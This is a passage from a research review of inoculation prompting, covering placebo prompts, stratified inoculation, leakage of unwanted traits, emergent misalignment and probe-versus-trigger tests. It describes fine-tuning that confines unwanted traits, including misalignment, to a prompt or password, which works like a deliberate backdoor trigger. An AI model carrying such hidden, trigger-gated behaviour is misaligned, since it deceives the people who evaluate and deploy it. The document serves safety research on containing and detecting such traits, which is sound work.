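Other experiments suggest that the content of the fixed sentence matters. In Tan's insecure-code experiment, a placebo prompt and a meaningless trigger string gave no protection, and in *Shifting the Gradient* neutral prompts neither lowered the loss nor weakened the pull toward evil before training. If conditionalisation alone explained the benefit, these sentences should have worked about as well as a relevant prompt.

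The protocols differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement. One is the number of different prompts in the training data. A single repeated sentence is the easiest pattern to learn, and protection in *Shifting the Gradient* weakened as the set of prompts grew, much as it did with Riché and Warncke's rewordings.

Another factor is whether the loss covers the user's text as well as the answers, as it does in *Shifting the Gradient* but not in Tan's Qwen experiments. It is unclear why this made the Spanish instruction suppress capitals more, but a wanted trait that disappears when the prompt is removed is a sign of conditionalisation.

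The test prompt also changes the result. A Qwen model that Tan's group had inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English, as wanted, 35% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant". Adding "Be concise" to the test prompt raised this to 75%, so a difference of that size between papers may be weak evidence about their training methods.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Riché and Warncke found that only one irrelevant prompt clearly reduced misalignment in the insecure-code experiment, and Tan's group tried only two. The placebo results are good evidence that a relevant prompt works better than an arbitrary one. But they can't show that the extra benefit comes from absorption, since a model may more easily associate malice with a sentence about malice.

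### Clean examples under other prompts

When every training example has the same inoculation prompt, nothing in the data shows how the model should behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add that evidence with *stratified inoculation prompting*:

1. Use a classifier to find examples that almost certainly show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.
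2. Put the inoculation prompt on all the other examples, including doubtful ones.
3. Give the clean examples a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements, instructions that ask for the opposite of the trait, and instructions not to follow the inoculation prompt.
4. Repeat the clean examples until they make up a larger share of the training data.

The main version repeats 250 clean examples to fill 1,250 of 5,000 training positions. The full paper version of *Don't Inoculate Everything* assigns the prompts after this repetition, so the same answer can appear under several prompts. In debiasing terms, the clean examples are counterexamples to the unwanted trait, and repeating them gives them more weight.

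Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured *leakage*, the average rate of the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. Across five pairs of traits, the stratified method reduced leakage to about the level of a model trained only on clean data, and it kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation. Giving the clean examples one neutral prompt restored much of the wanted trait but lowered leakage only modestly. The mixture lowered it further, including for kinds of prompt absent from the training data.

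Repetition mainly helped reduce leakage. For the wanted trait, the model needed more distinct clean examples. The method also reduced emergent misalignment more than ordinary inoculation did in both experiments that measured it, but misalignment came close to the original model's level in only one of them.

Its main drawback is that it needs clean data and a way to tell which examples are clean. Training on the clean examples alone also produces very little of the unwanted trait, so the contaminated examples are worth including only when they teach more of the wanted trait than the clean ones can. The more harmful classifier error is treating a contaminated example as clean, which teaches the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. Putting the inoculation prompt on a clean example does little harm. The experiments introduced these errors at random, whereas a real classifier may repeatedly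 miss the same kind of contaminated example.

The inoculation prompt still triggers the trait after training. To weaken this effect, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also put the prompt on some of the clean examples. This lowered the rate of the trait under the exact prompt without increasing leakage, although the decrease was not steady in every experiment. They also added a password to the prompt on contaminated examples and paired clean examples with wrong passwords or none. The trait then appeared mostly with the right password, which a developer could block in deployment. In some experiments, though, the password brought out part of the trait even with a neutral prompt. They used only supervised fine-tuning and haven't tested whether the trait stays confined to the prompt or password after further training.

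Adapters and vectors avoid part of this problem because users can't type them into a conversation, and in tests both generally left weaker triggers than inoculation prompts did.

### A readable shortcut and a reachable trait

Mendelson and Belinkov found that probes can often extract word overlap more easily from debiased classifiers than from ordinary ones. This resembles a trait that returns under a trigger, since in both cases the standard behavioural test misses something that remains in the model. But a probe measures how easily information can be extracted from the model, while a trigger test measures whether the trait reappears in its behaviour.

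A probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the clue, whether or not the model uses it. A trigger test shows that some text is still enough to elicit the behaviour, but not where in the network the behaviour comes from. Finding out whether fine-tuning contributed to it requires a comparison with the original model.

Being able to read a shortcut from a model therefore doesn't imply that some input can make the model use it. A debiased classifier has no system prompt, and nobody has shown that changing an MNLI sentence pair can make it rely on word overlap again. When Utama put the auxiliary model back, the old failures returned, but the auxiliary model already encoded the shortcut, so the result doesn't show that the main model had kept it.

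The reverse implication fails too, because a model may have learned a rule that produces a trait only when a cue is present. Its activations on ordinary prompts could then show little sign of the trait, and a probe trained on them might find nothing. Kwon's measure works on the test prompts themselves, and it detects how closely a prompt resembles the training context, not whether the model has the trait.

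Even when the absorbing term has its own weights, the main model can still learn conditional behaviour. In Clark's two-group dataset, the main model learned to counteract the shortcut token only when an end marker showed that the token was unreliable, and it kept doing so after the auxiliary was removed. The marker had the same role as a system prompt does for an inoculated model.

Removing the probe's direction from a debiased classifier's activations would test whether the classifier uses overlap. Researchers could run a similar test on an inoculated model by removing the direction that makes a trigger prompt resemble the training context. If the trigger then stopped working, the resemblance would be a cause of the trait's return, and developers could use it to search for triggers they had not thought to write.
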